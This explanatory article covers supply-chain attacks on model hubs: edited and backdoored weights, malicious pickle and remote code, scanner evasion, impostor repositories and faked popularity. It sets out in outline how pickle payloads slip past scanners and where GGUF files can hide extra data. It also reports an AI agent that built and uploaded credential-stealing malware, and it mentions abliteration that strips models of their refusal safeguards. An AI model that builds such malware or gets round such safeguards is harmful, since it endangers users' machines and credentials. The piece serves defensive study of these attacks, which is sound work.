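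The small size of the PoisonGPT edit would again help the attacker. If an edit changes the next token for m of N possible prompts, the expected value of μ is 1 − m/N. With 20 altered prompts in a million, the models would agree 99.998% of the time. Rarer alterations are harder for a benchmark to find, and they also make the copy appear more closely related to the original.

Some newer tests can give more detail about how two models are related. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) calculates the overall size of each weight matrix and compares how it varies from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, its methods distinguished between unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a shared base. They could also detect differences in later training, but a difference is not evidence of harm. A ROME edit would slightly change one of the 28 figures in one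 list.

*Stemma* (2026) defines two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other, so a positive result would fit either an intact GPT-J or PoisonGPT. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests based on a model's outputs, but they require the original developer's training data, which many companies don't release.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a practical way for ordinary users to test whether one model descends from another. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tool samples 100 to 300 MB of the weights instead of downloading about 15 GB, and takes about two minutes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. It cannot read repositories that contain only pickle files, as the main branch of GPT-J still did in April 2026.

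The tool can also label a model a "quantized copy", meaning the same weights at lower precision. It wrongly gave this label to Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity to the original was 0.9998, above the tool's threshold of 0.999 for a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir report the mistake themselves and note that the tool still identified the right parent.

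## Model repositories that run an attacker's code

An edited model like PoisonGPT causes harm only when a user asks a question the edit affects, but malicious code can do damage while the model is still loading. The upload doesn't have to contain a working model. The code can access whatever the loading program can, which on a company's server may include passwords, access keys and expensive graphics processors (GPUs). Attackers have mainly put such code in weight files saved in the pickle format or in Python files that the user allows the library to run.

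### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Python carries them out in order, keeping values on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. In the simplest example in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the instructions put a short text on the stack and stop, and Python returns the text.

Model weights need more than this. To rebuild a table of numbers, Python has to call functions from PyTorch, so the format has instructions for importing a function by name and for calling it. The format itself doesn't limit which functions a file may name. A malicious file therefore works in much the same way as an honest one:

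1. An import instruction puts a function on the stack. The attacker can't define a new function in the file, but Python has built-in functions that execute any text as a program.
2. Another instruction adds the text of the attacker's program.
3. A call instruction runs the function on that text. The program starts immediately, with the permissions of whoever is loading the model.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the weights as usual.

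Because of the last step, the user may not notice anything. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the altered file printed a message and then returned the text the user expected.

By default, PyTorch blocks this sequence by loading only weights and rejecting functions they don't need. Some other formats have similar weaknesses. Hugging Face also warns about Keras, another AI library, whose Lambda layers let a model include its own functions.

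### Code that the user permits

The Transformers library's remote code feature is designed to run the publisher's code, so an attacker can use it without abusing a file format. An entry in the repository's config.json specifies which of its Python files to use. If the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads and runs those files. It does this before reading any weights, so the code runs even if the repository contains none.

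According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, the Transformers documentation tells users to turn this setting on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. This is sensible, but many people who can run a model could not spot a well-hidden download in several hundred lines of unfamiliar code.

In 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws that let code run even when the user had refused it. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a single entry in a model's settings file made Transformers fetch and run code from the hub. This flaw affected versions released from 29 August 2025 until the fix on 4 March 2026, but only for users who had also installed the extra package kernels. The other flaw, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), concerned LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. In Transformers 5.2.0, settings supplied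 with the model could override the user's refusal. Protection therefore depends on keeping the library up to date as well as leaving the setting off.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header that describes the numbers is also limited to 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. The PyTorch Foundation, an industry body, took over the format in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

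This protection covers only the weights file. A repository with safetensors weights can still include remote code, a settings file that exploits a flaw in the library, or a second copy of the weights in pickle form. It can also include a script that users run themselves by following the description, like the loader that HiddenLayer found in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. GGUF has a comparable gap. Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that attackers have poisoned the chat templates in GGUF files. Safetensors also doesn't protect against false facts in the weights, so a safetensors copy of PoisonGPT would give the same wrong answer about the moon landing.

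### How the hub scans uploads

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository whenever the repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Several scanners run side by side. JFrog notes that Hugging Face built its pickle scanner, Picklescan, with Microsoft and later added commercial products. Hugging Face added Guardian in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages on Guardian and JFrog describe what each product looks for.

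| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Dangerous files in general, but not pickle exploits |
| Picklescan | Suspicious functions that a pickle file imports |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Malicious uses of code found in model files |

JFrog's scanner analyses the code because legitimate model files sometimes contain code, and flagging every one would be of little use.

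Scan results appear on the hub as badges. A missing badge may mean that the scan is pending, is still running, or has failed. When a scanner finds a file unsafe, the warning appears on the repository's page, where users who download by code won't see it.

Picklescan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they import, and compares these with lists of safe and dangerous functions. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof", but it also argues in its documentation that a malicious file will always contain a trace of a function like Python's eval, which runs text as code, so reading the instructions should reveal it.

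Later research undermines that argument. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed that many innocent-looking functions in common Python libraries can perform a dangerous operation internally. A pickle file can import one of these, so the name of the dangerous function never appears in the file. The researchers found 133 such functions, and the best scanner they tested missed 89% of them.

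They also found 22 ways that five widely used AI libraries load pickle data. Existing scanners entirely missed 19 of them. The researchers found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, and seven of these worked against every scanner tested. They reported the problems to the affected companies and projects and received $12,000 in rewards. The researchers built these files to get past scanners, so the percentages don't measure how many real attacks go undetected. The results do show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe when the attacker is capable.

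A list of forbidden functions will always be incomplete, since any new library may add more functions that should be on it. A list of permitted functions avoids this problem but can block legitimate models. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Liu and colleagues considered a general list of permitted functions impractical because AI libraries need different functions and keep changing. They also criticized Hugging Face's combination of the two, which leaves users to judge any function on neither list.

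The results in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) are more encouraging for permitted lists. The company's scanner caught all the malicious files in its test and passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, so the list seems to suit the models people publish, at least for now. The perfect score on malicious files is less impressive, because Trail of Bits made them by inserting payloads into the clean files.

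*SafePickle* (2026) uses machine learning instead of a fixed list. It correctly classified all nine malicious models in a set that researchers designed to evade scanners. On another collection, unlike its training data, its F1 score was 81.22%. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower this score, so the detector still makes a fair number of mistakes.

Better pickle scanners can't solve the problem of remote code. A Python file in a repository is supposed to be a program, and legitimate ones import libraries, read settings and download files, just as malicious ones do. A scanner therefore has to determine what the program would do and whether the user would object.

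### Company names, damaged files and a false DeepSeek

In 2024, Protect AI scanned more than 500,000 models on the hub and found both malicious pickle files and malicious remote code. The repository alshaya/mobilenet seemed to belong to the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. Its pickle file collected the user's environment variables, settings where programmers often keep access keys, and sent them to the attacker's server. Protect AI's open-source scanner flagged the file's use of a function that runs text as code. Hugging Face's scan gave no warning, even though its documentation uses that function as an example of the danger.

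The repository facebook-llama/custom_code impersonated Meta and used remote code. When somebody ran the model, three Python files sent requests to an outside website. An attacker or a security tester can use such requests to confirm that the code has run, so the payload would suit either a security test or the first stage of an attack. All three file names contained "glm", the name of a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, not Meta, so anyone who looked at the file list had a reason to be suspicious. Protect AI gave no download figures for either repository and did not say how long they had been online.

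In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two pickle models that opened a reverse shell. It called the technique nullifAI. The models exposed a weakness in Picklescan that an impersonator could have used, though neither borrowed a trusted name. One was called ballr7 and the other was named with a row of zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept.

The weakness was in how Picklescan handled damaged files. Both models had the payload at the beginning and a fault shortly after it. Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so it ran the payload before reaching the fault. Picklescan first checked whether the whole file was valid, and when it reached the fault, it reported an error without flagging the dangerous functions. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless program that wrote a small text file. Picklescan flagged the intact version but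 not the damaged one, although both wrote the file.

The two models also used an unusual kind of compression, which probably helped them avoid detection. But it also prevented PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack the file another way first. The number of people infected was therefore probably small, though ReversingLabs gave no download count. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report on 20 January and changed Picklescan to detect threats in damaged files.

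JFrog found a clearer impersonation in dtonala/DeepSeek-R2. Peles's *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* explains that the name appealed to people who knew DeepSeek-R1 and were eager to try its successor. The payload was XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The file was a pickle, while the official DeepSeek models use safetensors. A user who knew this could have recognised the fake without a scanner, but someone waiting for a new model may not be surprised by a new format. Peles did not report how many people downloaded the model or how long it was available.

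### The false Qwen2 models

On 30 March 2026, security researchers found a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model whose settings file described it as a Qwen2 model with 24 layers. Instead of weights, it contained a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it after the researchers reported it.

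This is a weak case of impersonation. Neither the account nor the repository had Qwen in its name, so a user choosing by name had no reason to think the model came from Alibaba. The researchers concluded that the settings were there only to make the repository load through Transformers. The account uploaded files repeatedly in two sessions, including five times within 11 minutes, which the researchers interpreted as an attacker improving the payload. The repeated uploads and the word "Testing" in the account's name could equally mean that somebody was running an experiment. Some of the 108 downloads may have been the uploader's own.

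On the hub, every scanner result was either "No issue" or "Queued". Hugging Face says a scan can take up to a few minutes, but some were still queued two days after the last upload. The finished scans missed a command readable as plain text inside the file. The researchers attributed this to the file's older PyTorch archive format, which PyTorch could still open but the scanners either failed to read or skipped. Academic researchers had already described this gap. Users running PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default setting should still have been safe, because PyTorch would have blocked the function the payload needed.

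The file was too small to contain a real model. The researchers estimated that a model with these settings would need about 300 MB, roughly 30,000 times the file's size. A hub could check for such mismatches automatically, although an attacker could get around a simple size check by padding the file with meaningless numbers.

A much larger group of fakes appeared in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, Antipov (2026) reported on 31 October in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models for testing. The attacker hoped to reach people who run models on GPU servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The disguise was shrewd because an administrator may load a tiny model just to check that a server works, without caring much who published it.

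The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained no model. If the user allowed remote code to run, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have secured the server.

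Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. After Pluto complained, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version with a script that could take over a server by breaking out of its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs.

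Antipov does not say exactly how long qwen2-tiny was online, but it cannot have been up for more than about two months when Pluto Security recorded the download figure. Hugging Face had blocked it by the time of the article, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still available.

The hub's scanners found nothing wrong with qwen2-tiny. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the malicious script was an ordinary Python file. The attacker only had to find users who had turned on remote code, and didn't need to disguise a pickle or exploit a flaw in Transformers.

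Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl, or less than 18 cents per download of qwen2-tiny. If most of those downloads had led to a GPU server mining for weeks, the attacker would probably have earned far more. The researchers warned against counting downloads as infected servers, but they did see nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. So there were probably real victims, but far fewer than the number of downloads.

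The researchers believed that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but they did not identify a person or group. The code had comments in simplified Chinese, and the attacker used servers on Alibaba Cloud and worked at hours that fit this view.

### A false Llama model built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The name suggested a derivative of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, but instead of model weights the files contained a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the program, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent, a cyberattack tool called ARTEX, was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

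The agent prepared several ways for the payload to run. It put the payload in Python files that would run as remote code and in two pickle files, one in an old PyTorch format. It also tried to exploit the chat template. PyTorch's default restriction would have stopped the pickle files, but a user who had allowed remote code would still have been exposed.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine. This was a test, but the payload worked as designed and published the data it found there, including the agent's API key, database password and task list. The data showed that the machine was also running a phishing server, which helped JFrog understand the operation.

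The payload saved stolen data as a new file in the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the code, rather than sending it to a separate server. In a company's network monitoring, this traffic could look like a developer uploading a model. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

The account next published nine malformed repositories to test how a program loads tokenizers. About five hours after uploading the false Llama model, the agent uploaded mistral-7b-utterance under a new account name. This model used the name of the French developer Mistral. It had no weights, so Hugging Face had no pickle file to scan and showed no warning. Its code searched for the folders, databases and settings of what appeared to be one model-hosting service, so the agent may have had a specific target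 by then.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two of them, apparently meant to hold stolen data, were empty. JFrog found no victim other than the agent.

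## Copied descriptions and manufactured popularity

A new repository on a model hub has no description, likes or downloads. An impostor with a convincing name still needs these, because visitors are likely to question a supposed OpenAI model with three downloads. In May 2026, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, acquired all three in less than a day and reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list. The uploader had copied nearly all of the description from OpenAI, and the repository's popularity was almost certainly fake.

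### A genuine description with one changed instruction

OpenAI released the real model on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Privacy Filter finds and masks personal details, account numbers, passwords and access keys in text. OpenAI stressed that the model can run on the user's own machine, so confidential text never has to leave it. Many people who wanted the model therefore probably handled sensitive data and expected to install something locally, which suited an attacker who wanted to steal passwords.

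The attacker kept the model's name and changed only the publisher's, by four letters, which is a bigger difference than most spelling checks would flag. HiddenLayer, which identified the fake on 7 May, found that its model card was an almost word-for-word copy of OpenAI's. The copy included the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model, so a careful visitor who followed it would have reached a genuine document and might well have felt reassured. A link from OpenAI's announcement to the repository is much better evidence, because anyone can link to OpenAI but outsiders can't add links to its announcement. A user who followed the announcement's link to the hub would have found the real repository.

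Popular models tend to have more detailed model cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to source code and research papers. The groups overlap a good deal, and in a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one has the longer card only about 65% of the time. The study also doesn't show that long cards attract users, because well-known developers may write more. Still, an impostor who copies a famous card gets its length, examples and links without any work.

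The fake card differed from the original only where it told users to copy the whole repository to their computer and run one of two scripts, depending on their operating system. The main script began with harmless code that imitated a model being trained. A function whose name suggested a file integrity check then fetched the attacker's instructions from a public site for sharing text.

On Windows, those instructions installed a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and login details for other servers. It also took screenshots and tried to disable some of Windows' security monitoring. On Linux and macOS the attack failed without an error message.

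Because the instructions were on another site, the attacker could change the payload without editing the repository. Hugging Face scans a repository when its files change, so a new payload would not have triggered a new scan.

HiddenLayer describes infection only through the scripts, which users had to run themselves. The instruction to run them was on the model's page, so the attacker needed people to visit it. Someone who loaded the model with a line of Python without opening the page would not have seen the instruction, just as they would have missed the warning that PoisonGPT's publishers put on their model's page.

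### What 244,000 downloads can mean

The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that both figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The download figure is easier to inflate than it looks. The 244,000 downloads over 18 hours average just under four a second, a rate one ordinary program can reach. The program wouldn't need to fetch the model, because the hub also counts requests for information about a settings file. The attacker wouldn't need many accounts either, since the figures are "not deduplicated by user", according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*.

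Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one internet address downloads from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. Hugging Face's explanation of model downloads mentions no such grouping. Under the dataset rule, one address could add at most 12 downloads an hour, or 216 in 18 hours, so an attacker would have needed about 1,130 addresses to reach 244,000. A criminal with a large network of infected machines could still have done this, but the fraud would have been more expensive. The rule would also undercount honest users, because everyone in an office may share one address.

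Even without fraud, a model's download count is a poor measure of how many people use it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, notes that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. The totals can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and serve it to many customers.

Yet the same study found that Hugging Face's figures correlate strongly with all the other available usage data. Those comparisons cover the wider market for open models, where many separate users contribute to the totals. A day-old repository has no history of such widespread use, so one program can account for nearly all of its count.

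It is therefore unknown how many people downloaded the fake Privacy Filter, but the number who ran its scripts on Windows will be smaller. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also suggested that the attackers had produced some of the downloads themselves. Düzgün was less careful, describing 2,428 downloads of other malicious models as "2400+ Victims" in a headline.

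Hugging Face could probably narrow the range. For an extra fee, it gives large customers a log of every request for their own models, including the type of request, the program that sent it and a coded form of the user's identity or internet address. If it kept similar records for Open-OSS/privacy-filter, they could show whether the requests came from thousands of places or a handful. But Hugging Face offers these logs only to the model's publisher, which in this case was the attacker.

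### Likes and the trending list

Likes take more effort to fake than downloads because each one needs an account. HiddenLayer examined the names of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository:

| Form of the account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, hyphen, surname and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Any other form | 10 |

Real users choose names in many different ways, but 98.5% of the names here fitted two templates, so a program most likely created the accounts in bulk. The pattern doesn't prove that any particular account was fake, since many real people use names like these. At most a few of the likes seem to have come from people who had found the model and wanted to recommend it.

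An attacker doesn't need many likes to stand out. Wu and colleagues collected nearly 2.7 million models. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights, only about 7% had two or more likes. EleutherAI's GPT-J, one of the better-known open models of its time, has collected about 1,460 likes since 2021, and the fake gained nearly half as many in less than a day.

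Likes also appear to matter most for the trending list. Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face, who compiled a daily record of the 20 highest-ranked repositories, wrote in its description that the ranking reflects likes from the last week, and warned that some users might be tempted to generate fake ones. The exact formula does not seem to be public. When a user asked about it in the hub's forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was that Hugging Face had probably not published it.

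If Lesage's description still holds, the 667 likes did more to put the fake in first place than the 244,000 downloads. heise assumed that the attackers had automated downloads to raise the ranking, which is still possible because the formula may have changed or may include both likes and downloads. Either way, the downloads would have been useful because visitors see the count on the model's page.

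Likes and downloads normally provide partly separate evidence, because the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36 in Wu and colleagues' data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Visitors might expect to be able to check one number against the other, but this doesn't work when one person has faked both.

A repository in first place on the list is seen by users who weren't looking for it, and some of them may download or like it, which helps to keep it there. The totals then mix real and false activity. The attacker presumably concentrated the 667 likes in a few hours to reach that position, since the ranking was based on the last week and the same likes spread over a year would hardly have affected it.

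### Six more repositories

The fake likes helped HiddenLayer find more malware. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. All six contained a script that worked nearly the same way and fetched its instructions from the same address.

| Repository under anthfu | Well-known name it borrowed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek |
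| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF | Qwen and Anthropic's Claude |
| Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF | GLM |
| supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2 | Google's Gemma |
| Bonsai-8B-gguf | Bonsai |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the exact name of a model that DeepSeek publishes under its own account. The other five names contained "GGUF", as the names of conversions for home use normally do. Most were long strings of technical terms, which would not have looked odd to a user accustomed to legitimate derivatives.

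An impostor who uploads a converted model also needs fewer likes to look normal. Wu and colleagues found that compressed versions made up 31.1% of the models with few likes but 14.7% of those with many, while their share barely differed between models with few downloads and those with many. They suggest that people download compressed versions for practical use but don't see them as separate work that deserves a like.

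HiddenLayer gave no download figures for the six anthfu repositories, so it is unclear whether anyone used them. They had apparently been online for about two weeks when the company found them. Unlike them, the later fake imitated a single new, much-discussed release and had hundreds of likes. Perhaps the attacker tried something more ambitious because the first six had drawn too few visitors, but the same person could equally have planned both efforts from the start.

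The attacker's identity is uncertain. On 26 April, a server that delivered the false Privacy Filter's malware was also distributing a program that contacted a machine known from an earlier attack through npm. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers attribute the malware in that earlier attack exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer did not name a group, but it called the campaigns "possibly linked" and thought they were probably part of a broader operation against open-source software. The shared server is weak evidence for this, because different criminals can use the same server.

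### Why impostors follow new releases

HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter 15 days after OpenAI released the real one. The first weeks after a release are a good time for an impostor because many people are looking for the model, and few have used it before or know its exact address. A recent upload date also looks normal then, though a year later a visitor might question it. Rapid growth is less suspicious too, since a successful release can gain thousands of downloads overnight.

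An earlier attack on Python programmers followed DeepSeek's sudden fame. On 29 January 2025, a user called bvk published two packages on PyPI, deepseeek and deepseekai, which seemed to let other software use DeepSeek's models. The account dated from June 2023 but had published nothing else. When someone ran either package's command, it collected information about the user and the computer, including any access keys stored in environment variables.

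The security company behind Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* was scanning new uploads as they appeared. Its timeline shows how quickly a registry can react:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:52 | bvk publishes deepseeek |
| 16:13 | bvk publishes deepseekai |
| 16:21 | PyPI blocks installation of both packages |
| 16:42 | PyPI has deleted both packages |

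The first package was available to installation tools for less than 29 minutes and the second for about eight, yet together they were downloaded 222 times. PyPI records which program made each download, so its figures are easier to interpret than Hugging Face's total. Only 18 came from pip, the usual tool for installing Python packages. Another 18 came from bandersnatch, which automatically copies packages to mirror sites. The remaining 186 came from web browsers, general download programs and other tools.

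Some people may have installed the packages after downloading them another way, so the number of victims could exceed 18. But 18 is probably closer to the true number than 222, and the theft began only when someone who had installed a package ran its command.

Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless but thought the excitement about DeepSeek could have produced many more victims if the packages had stayed up longer. One package was named DeepSeek with an extra e, and the other was DeepSeek with "ai" at the end. The attacker made no known attempt to fake popularity, but so many people were searching for DeepSeek that an attacker could hope for victims anyway.

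### What changed after the takedown

Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter and confirmed to HiddenLayer that the repository had broken the site's terms of service. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the related repositories were also taken down. In mid-May, the news service of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC wrote that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had made a public statement. There is no public sign that Hugging Face has since changed how it counts downloads or ranks trending repositories.

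Several famous models' download totals fell in June, apparently because of a fault in Hugging Face's counter. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reports that the total for Qwen3.5-4B dropped by 1.7 million in five days, seven times the fake's entire count, and that the total for the genuine DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by about 10%. Hugging Face could in theory have been removing artificial requests, but one of its employees called the falling totals a known issue that the team was working on.

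The hub could make popularity harder to fake by applying its dataset rule to models, or by giving less weight to likes from new accounts. Limiting the top of the trending list to verified publishers would have stopped Open-OSS, but would also exclude most independent developers. A minimum account age would probably catch careless attackers but miss patient ones. The account behind the DeepSeek packages, for example, was 19 months old when it first published anything.

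*Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 1 December 2026) reported that JFrog had found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face advertising cheats for computer games. The pages were Spaces, which are meant for demonstrating AI models, and they promoted 1,559 repositories on GitHub. In the one case JFrog followed to the end, the download was a password-stealing program. The attackers weren't imitating AI models, but like attackers who do, they had to make new repositories look established.

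To make their GitHub repositories look popular, the attackers had their accounts exchange about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 for each repository. The group had 1,557 accounts, so each must have starred about one in seven of its repositories on average. A platform can look for such clusters, as HiddenLayer did when it found anthfu through the accounts that followed it. One download page also displayed an antivirus result of "Clean (0/72)" with no scan report to support it.

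The GitHub accounts were only weeks old, but most of the 175 on Hugging Face dated from 2025, and JFrog believed the attackers had hijacked some of them. A rule against likes from new accounts would not have affected the older accounts. Both platforms were still investigating when JFrog published its findings.

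## False claims of descent from a known model

The impostor behind Open-OSS needed a publisher name that people would mistake for OpenAI's, but an attacker can avoid this by publishing a supposed derivative of a known model, because derivatives normally come from strangers. On 22 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account, Mir2k, created the repository Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. Users would not have expected Alibaba, which makes Qwen, to publish such a file. The model worked, but the file also contained a Windows program for taking over the user's computer.

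### What the name borrows

The name describes a chain of work by several parties, and each part borrows from a different one.

| Part of the name | What it tells the user | Whose reputation it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui | Who removed the safeguards | Presumably huihui-ai, a publisher of such models |
| Qwen3.5-9B | The original model and its size | Alibaba |
| abliterated | The method of removing the safeguards | Earlier models made this way |
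| GGUF | The file format | The volunteers who convert models for home use |

Only the account name, Mir2k, referred to the actual publisher, and it had no reputation at all.

Honest publishers build names the same way. The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, recommends file names that start with the base model, followed by its size, the purpose of any further training, the version and the encoding. One of its examples is Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B-F16.gguf. A GGUF file also has fields for the model's author, its organisation and the person who compressed it, but whoever makes the file can fill these in as ordinary text.

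Users are accustomed to getting GGUF files from strangers because developers usually release only the full-precision weights, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. In April 2026 they counted about 180,000 repositories with these files on Hugging Face. Strangers are usually the only source of abliterated models, because developers rarely publish versions of their own models with the safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker reports that abliteration grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and others, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request.

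### Who confirms a model's parent

A publisher declares a model's parent by writing the parent's address in the base_model field at the top of the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the hub then shows the parent on the model's page and lets users search for all models derived from that parent. If the publisher doesn't specify whether the model is a fine-tune, a merge, a compressed version or an adapter (a small add-on to the original weights), the hub infers it. A merge can have several parents.

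The `base_model` field also places the model in a family tree that visitors can browse. Acting for Hugging Face, Aarsen proposed adding the field to another organisation's model in *Add `base_model` to let HF make a link between the models*, and that organisation accepted the change. The parent model's developer had no part in the exchange. Hugging Face's instructions include no step for that developer to confirm the claim, and Ritch (2026) states in *Spanner* that the hub's parent labels "are not verified".

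Most publishers don't fill in the field for a model's parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared parent for 29.6% of 1,922,385 models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that more than half of models come with no statement of how their makers reused an earlier one. A missing parent is therefore no sign of fraud, and an impostor who fills in the field may look more careful than the average honest publisher.

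Ritch checked 101 of these labels by comparing weights. The method gives a distance of 0 for identical models and about 1.571 for unrelated ones. Two models were as far from their declared parents as unrelated models would be. One was inference-optimization's Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, which has half as many parameters as its listed parent. But the method also gives a distance of 1.565 between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, even though the smaller model was cut down from the larger one and then trained further. The 0.5B model may have been made in a similar way.

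Eight other models had slightly wrong labels. They listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights differed from it by about 9.5% and from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by only 0.09%. This looks like carelessness and would mislead hardly anyone about who made the original. Ritch's sample was too small and too selective to estimate how common false labels are across the whole hub.

Checking declared parents on a large scale would be cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of eight billion parameters would cost $30 in computing time, excluding downloads. At that rate, checking the 441,895 text-generation models on the hub in November would cost about $13,000, assuming they averaged that size and each was compared only with its declared parent. At present such checks depend on volunteers. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in September 2024 people compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which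 its makers had promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that they did not support the claims made about it.

Tests of descent would expose the false Llama model that an AI agent uploaded in November 2026, because it had no weights, but they would probably have supported Mir2k's claim of descent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can read GGUF files, and a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. The harmful content would not have affected the score because Mir2k had put it outside the weights.

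### A program hidden after the weights

Düzgün found the Mir2k models for the security project Malspark by scanning every public model repository on Hugging Face. The attack used two features of the GGUF format, which arranges a file in this order:

1. A header gives the version of the format and the number of entries that follow.
2. The metadata holds the model's name, its settings and usually the chat template.
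3. A table lists every tensor, meaning each block of numbers that makes up the weights, with its size and position.
4. After some padding come the weights themselves.

A program that runs the model uses the table to find each tensor and reads nothing else in the last part. Let s be the position where the weights start, oᵢ the distance from there to the start of tensor i, and nᵢ that tensor's length in bytes. The model's data then ends at

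E = s + max (oᵢ + nᵢ),

where the maximum is over all the tensors. If the weights start at byte 1,024 and the last of two tensors starts 4,096 bytes later and is 2,048 bytes long, then E is 7,168. A file of 10,000 bytes would have 2,832 bytes that the program never reads. Anyone can add data there without affecting the model's answers.

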